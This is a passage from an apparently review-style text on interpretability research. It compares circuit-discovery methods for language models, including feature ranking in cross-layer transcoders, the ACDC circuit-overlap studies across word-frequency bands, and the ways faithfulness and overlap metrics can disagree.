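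A high score does not reliably predict how useful a circuit will be. When Seth and colleagues used ten ways of ranking components to decide what to delete from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the rankings with better patching scores tended to leave a less accurate model, with a rank correlation of −0.78. In a separate test that stored part of the model at low numerical precision, zero-ablation scores predicted how much accuracy survived, with a correlation of 0.73. Most of these experiments used a single random seed, and the deletion result comes from one model and one task, so the exact correlations matter less than the disagreement. Seth and colleagues conclude that the diagnostics need not agree and should be kept separate.

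### Choosing features from a cross-layer transcoder

Component-level benchmarks do not show whether the choice of discovery method matters as much for features. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) tested this in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, using existing cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. All the methods they compared choose from the same list of features and differ only in how they rank them. For each prompt, a method keeps the K highest-ranked features, counting a feature separately at each token where it appears.

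The simplest method ranks features by how active they are. Another patches them one at a time. A third adapts RelP to CLTs. Chen and colleagues add their own version of attribution patching, which allows for a feature writing to several layers:

S(f, t) = Σ_s (Δa_f(t) · W_f^(s))ᵀ ∇_s m

Here Δa_f(t) is the change in feature f at token t between the clean and the corrupted prompt, W_f^(s) is the vector f writes at place s, and ∇_s m is the gradient of the output measure m at s.

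A refinement of this method looks for features that matter only in combination. Let M be the amount of behaviour that a set of features restores. For a feature b just below the cut-off and a feature c already in the circuit, the extra effect of having both is

M({b, c}) − M({b}) − M({c})

Chen and colleagues compute this interaction for eight sampled partners of each borderline feature and move the feature up the ranking if the typical value is positive. For example, a feature for tokens that begin with J had a positive interaction of about 0.16 with a later feature for given names. The J feature's interaction with a feature for "Jacob" was −0.38, as expected if the two overlap.

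The next table shows how far the reduced model's predictions were from Llama-3.2-1B's on the Mary-and-John task, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better).

| Ranking method | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Patching one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Adapted RelP | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Attribution patching | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
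| With interactions | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

With 50 features, the version with interactions is 0.10 ahead of RelP, but the standard deviations are around 0.6, so the order could easily differ from prompt to prompt. By 200 features the three gradient-based methods are almost level, and Chen and colleagues report that the methods effectively converge from 400. They also consider circuits of that size too large for people to understand, so the choice of method matters most for circuits small enough to read.

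Patching one feature at a time works well at first but then hardly improves. Chen and colleagues found that it gave a nonzero effect for only about 185 features on average in Gemma and 255 in Llama, so the rest could be ranked only by chance. They attribute this to redundancy, which Wang and colleagues had also seen among attention heads. Features with the same activation on both prompts can't explain why attribution patching keeps improving, because they would score zero under both methods. A CLT seems to make redundancy worse by spreading a function over many features, so finding that ablating one feature has no effect is weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

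The best circuits with 200 features had a faithfulness of only 0.43 in Llama and 0.55 in Gemma, so they left much of the models' behavior unexplained. Similar scores also do not show whether the methods selected the same features.

### Why overlap and faithfulness can part

*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the 2024 study that applied integrated gradients to edges, argued against judging a circuit by its overlap with another one. In an invented example, two circuits have 100 edges each and share 95, so their overlap is 0.90 (95 of 105 distinct edges). If one of the five edges missing from the second circuit is the only route by which the subject's number reaches the verb, that circuit may have a faithfulness of 0. Conversely, in a model with redundant subcircuits, two circuits can each be faithful and share no edges.

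The measure in this example is the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It gives every edge equal weight, but a circuit's faithfulness depends heavily on which edges are missing. Low overlap alone therefore can't show that a model uses two mechanisms.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested that inference on a copying task. The model reads a sequence of unrelated words, sees the beginning of the sequence again, and should predict the word that came next the first time. The conditions differ only in how common the words are in the model's training data. Four conditions each use words from one frequency band, from rare to common, and a fifth samples words in proportion to their frequency. The researchers ran ACDC three times in each condition, with new words every time, on five Pythia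 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped by 0.39 on average, and two from different bands by 0.37. The difference between bands is statistically reliable in all five models, but it is small compared with the variation between runs. A researcher with only one circuit for rare words and one for common words might well have mistaken this variation for evidence of two mechanisms.

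The circuits also mostly worked on words from other frequency bands. In the largest model, they gave the right word 88% of the time on their own band and an average of 86% of the time on others. But circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. That could explain the difference, but a 20-point gap means the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

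### What the shared edges do

To find out what the differing edges contribute, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from a core of edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. They then added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on words in that band and in the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the gain carried over. Across the models, this share ranged from 81% to 97%.

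It is not entirely clear which edges the test added. The paper describes them as edges that appear in one condition only, and reports elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing. Yet in all five models the gain from adding them equals the entire gap between the core and the complete circuit. The test may therefore have added every edge outside the core, including edges that several bands share, and one would expect those to help on other bands. The accuracy of complete circuits on each other's words does not depend on which edges the test added.

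The edges found in all five conditions do badly by themselves in large models, reaching only 14% of the complete circuit's accuracy at 1.4 billion parameters. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges common to all five probably do badly alone because the model has several routes for the same information and ACDC keeps a different one each time, so an edge on a working route can be missing from two of the five circuits. Of the edges found in only one condition, 87–93% appeared in just one of that condition's three runs.

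To check that their test could detect a difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers that use two mechanisms. The first token determines which rule the model follows, either copying from the prompt or recalling an answer memorised in training. Ablations confirmed that six models relied on different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, but it might miss a subtle one.

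Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the core analyses on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose between "is" and "are" after a misleading noun. Circuits again varied in structure and worked across bands, and edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy. The asymmetry between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models, so it doesn't seem to be a general property of rare words.

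### Two disagreements about edges

Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared ACDC with attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. The two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.28 to 0.60. At equal size, the gradient method's circuits were far less accurate than ACDC's, with 2% accuracy compared with 88% in the largest model. The gradient method needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to recover half of the model's accuracy.

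The method's lead on MIB is compatible with its poor small circuits here. Most of MIB's score comes from circuits much larger than ACDC's, which here kept 2.8% of the edges in the largest model. MIB also compares only two candidate answers, while in the copying task the right word has to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary.

A circuit's score also depends on which connections the test leaves active. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the core shared by all conditions, its accuracy rose by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. The extra accuracy came from connections outside the core.

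The faithfulness scores of sparse feature circuits have the same weakness, because Marks and colleagues keep or ablate nodes and leave the connections between the remaining ones intact. Arora and colleagues found a gap between node and edge scores in their neuron circuits. A feature circuit with a good node score could still have many wrong edges, and two such circuits could differ in most of their edges and still score the same.

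### More than one correct explanation

Two circuits can disagree without either being wrong. Méloux and colleagues (2025), whose study Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise, trained small MLPs on logical functions and listed all the candidate explanations. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that each passed causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size.

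One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit is active only when both of its inputs are active. If activity means "true", the unit computes AND. If activity means "false", its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes OR. No intervention on the unit can show which interpretation is right, because both describe the same behaviour under different encodings. Only the meaning of the inputs and outputs, which the rest of the network determines, could settle it.

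In a larger model, any of three situations would produce the same variety of circuits. The discovery method may be noisy, the model may have one mechanism that several small subgraphs capture equally well, or it may run several mechanisms in parallel. Bayat Makou and colleagues have direct evidence of noise, but they note that only ablating several circuits together could show that the model contains parallel mechanisms. If removing one faithful circuit leaves the behaviour intact and removing two destroys it, the model had a redundant mechanism.

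### Comparing circuits whose features have different names

All the overlaps above rely on matching components by name, which works because head 1 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is the same object in every study. Features can't be matched by number in this way, because feature 4,012 of one transcoder has no special relation to feature 4,012 of another, even if the two transcoders differ only in their random starting weights. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether feature circuits vary as much as component-level circuits do. Using features might reduce the variation, because a head that does several jobs can belong to a circuit for several reasons, but it might also increase it, because the nodes then depend on a second round of training.

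Consistency is easiest to test within a single set of features, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. Because the features have the same names in every circuit, one could rerun discovery on new prompts and count how many features reappear. An overlap of 0.37 between two feature circuits would be impossible to interpret without this baseline for ordinary variation.

To compare circuits from two transcoders, researchers first have to match their features, for example by the similarity of the vectors they write. Suppose one transcoder has a single feature for plural nouns, and another has separate features for people, animals and objects, whose three vectors are perpendicular, equal in length and add up to the single feature's direction. Each of the three then has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with the single feature. At a threshold of 0.7, none of them matches, so the overlap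 is zero even though the combined direction is the same. Cross-layer transcoders are also harder to compare with per-layer ones, because one cross-layer feature can replace a chain of per-layer features, as it did for Copenhagen.

Comparing effects avoids some of these problems, because both circuits describe the same language model. Researchers could suppress one circuit's plural features in the original model and check whether the other circuit's plural features also weaken on the same sentences. They could also test whether both circuits predict the same changes in the model's answer on sentences that were not used to find either circuit. Agreement would show that the circuits capture the same influence under different names. Given the results of Méloux and colleagues, it would not show that the labels are the only correct ones.

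The rule of keeping what appears in at least three of five runs could also be applied to transcoder circuits. One would train five transcoders with different seeds, build a circuit from each, and keep the groups of features that recur in at least three. The result may depend on the type of transcoder. In TopK transcoders with up to about 256,000 features, the recurring features are mostly near-copies of single neurons, so the resulting circuit might be mostly a circuit of neurons.
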